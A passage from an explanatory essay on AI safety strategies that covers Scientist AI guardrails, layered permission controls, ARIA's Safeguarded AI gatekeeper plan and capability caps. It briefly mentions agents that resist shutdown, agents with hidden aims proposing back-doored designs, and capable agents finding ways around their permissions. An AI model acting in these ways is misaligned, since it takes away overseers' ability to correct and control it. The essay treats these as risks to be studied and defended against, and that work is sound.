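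Lu and Bengio propose collecting such evidence and sharing it between organisations and countries. This could provide some of the warning in the 2030 scenario without losing a city, although a report of a near miss would probably persuade fewer politicians than a disaster would. The proposal also depends on operators having the time and freedom to investigate. A company racing its competitors might record near misses and do nothing about them.

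### Three combined designs

The hospital's system most closely matches a 2025 suggestion from Bengio's group, in which an agent works only within a narrow field and Scientist AI checks its actions. This design restricts the agent's intelligence and affordances and adds a guardrail that has no goals, but it gives up the general agents that many customers want. The group doubts that a guardrail alone can guarantee the safety of general agents. It thinks stronger guarantees would require constraints on the agent's own design, perhaps by building the agent around Scientist AI.

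Lu and Bengio's September 2026 paper proposes limiting an agent's information, tools, permissions and network access, and adding both Scientist AI and conventional software checks, without capping the agent's ability. They argue for this mixture because recent incidents involved failures of both the models' judgement and the surrounding controls. For example, Scientist AI would estimate whether a software update might interrupt an essential service, while other checks would confirm that the agent had permission to install it and had identified the right server. They sensibly claim only that the controls are "partially independent", but they do not estimate how often the controls would fail together.

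The third design came from Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that could verify those guarantees. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, gives one example of such a guarantee, an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, which is much like LawZero's rule.

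ARIA's approach could ease the conflict between a strong guardrail and a capability cap. An AI system would do the difficult work of finding a proof, for instance that a network controlling a power grid keeps it stable, and a small, trusted program would check it. The checker would not need to be as intelligent as the AI system. But the proof is only as reliable as the mathematical model of the grid, and people still have to decide what counts as safe. The plan therefore adds monitoring to detect when the real world stops matching the model.

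In November 2025 ARIA (2025) explained that it had dropped a planned machine-learning phase of the programme because it expected many of the necessary AI abilities to arrive soon anyway. It moved £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme no longer aims to make every powerful system pass through one. It now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. This could still strengthen a combined system, since software with fewer flaws gives a capable agent fewer ways around its permissions.

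### Using one strategy to buy time for another

The layers can be introduced at different times. A company can restrict an agent's permissions today, while a full version of the Predictor may take years. Bengio and colleagues propose working on short-term and long-term projects at the same time, so that the best available protection is ready whenever danger arises. They would first adapt an existing model into a guardrail with weaker guarantees, and later train Scientist AI from scratch. 80,000 Hours describes a further stage in which Bengio hopes to build capable agents around the same predictor.

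A capability cap could provide time for this work, but only if it lasts long enough. Suppose dangerous ability requires 100 times the effective compute that the cap allows. By the earlier estimates, developers would reach it in about 2.6 years, or about 11 years if a research ban worked. A Predictor that needed five years of development would be ready in time only with the research ban, and only if the cap made an exception for its training.

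The Predictor could then help people decide whether to lift the cap. Bengio's group would use it to study whether and how anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. An agent with hidden aims might propose a design with a back door, whereas an honest predictor would have no reason to. This answers MIRI's worry that systems strong enough to help with alignment may not be trustworthy, but not its other worry, that trustworthy systems may be too weak to solve the problem. Bengio and colleagues do not treat a permanent cap as the obvious goal, because they think people might eventually need a safe superintelligent agent to defend themselves against a rogue one.

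Developers can also keep a method in reserve. Dung and Mai give the example of agents that begin to resist being shut down. If this became a serious problem, developers would benefit from having another training method that made it less likely. Somebody would have to pay to develop that method before it was needed, and a company under competitive pressure may not do so. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects would be better able to bear such costs.

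The main danger of buying time is that people may use it to make AI more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues argue that as long as AI systems remain safe, researchers will keep increasing their power, so a successful safety measure may not last. A government could counter this by raising the capability cap only after inspectors had tested the permissions and the guardrail separately against agents of the strength it would newly allow. The inspectors would have to be independent of the developer, because a developer would profit from passing its own tests.
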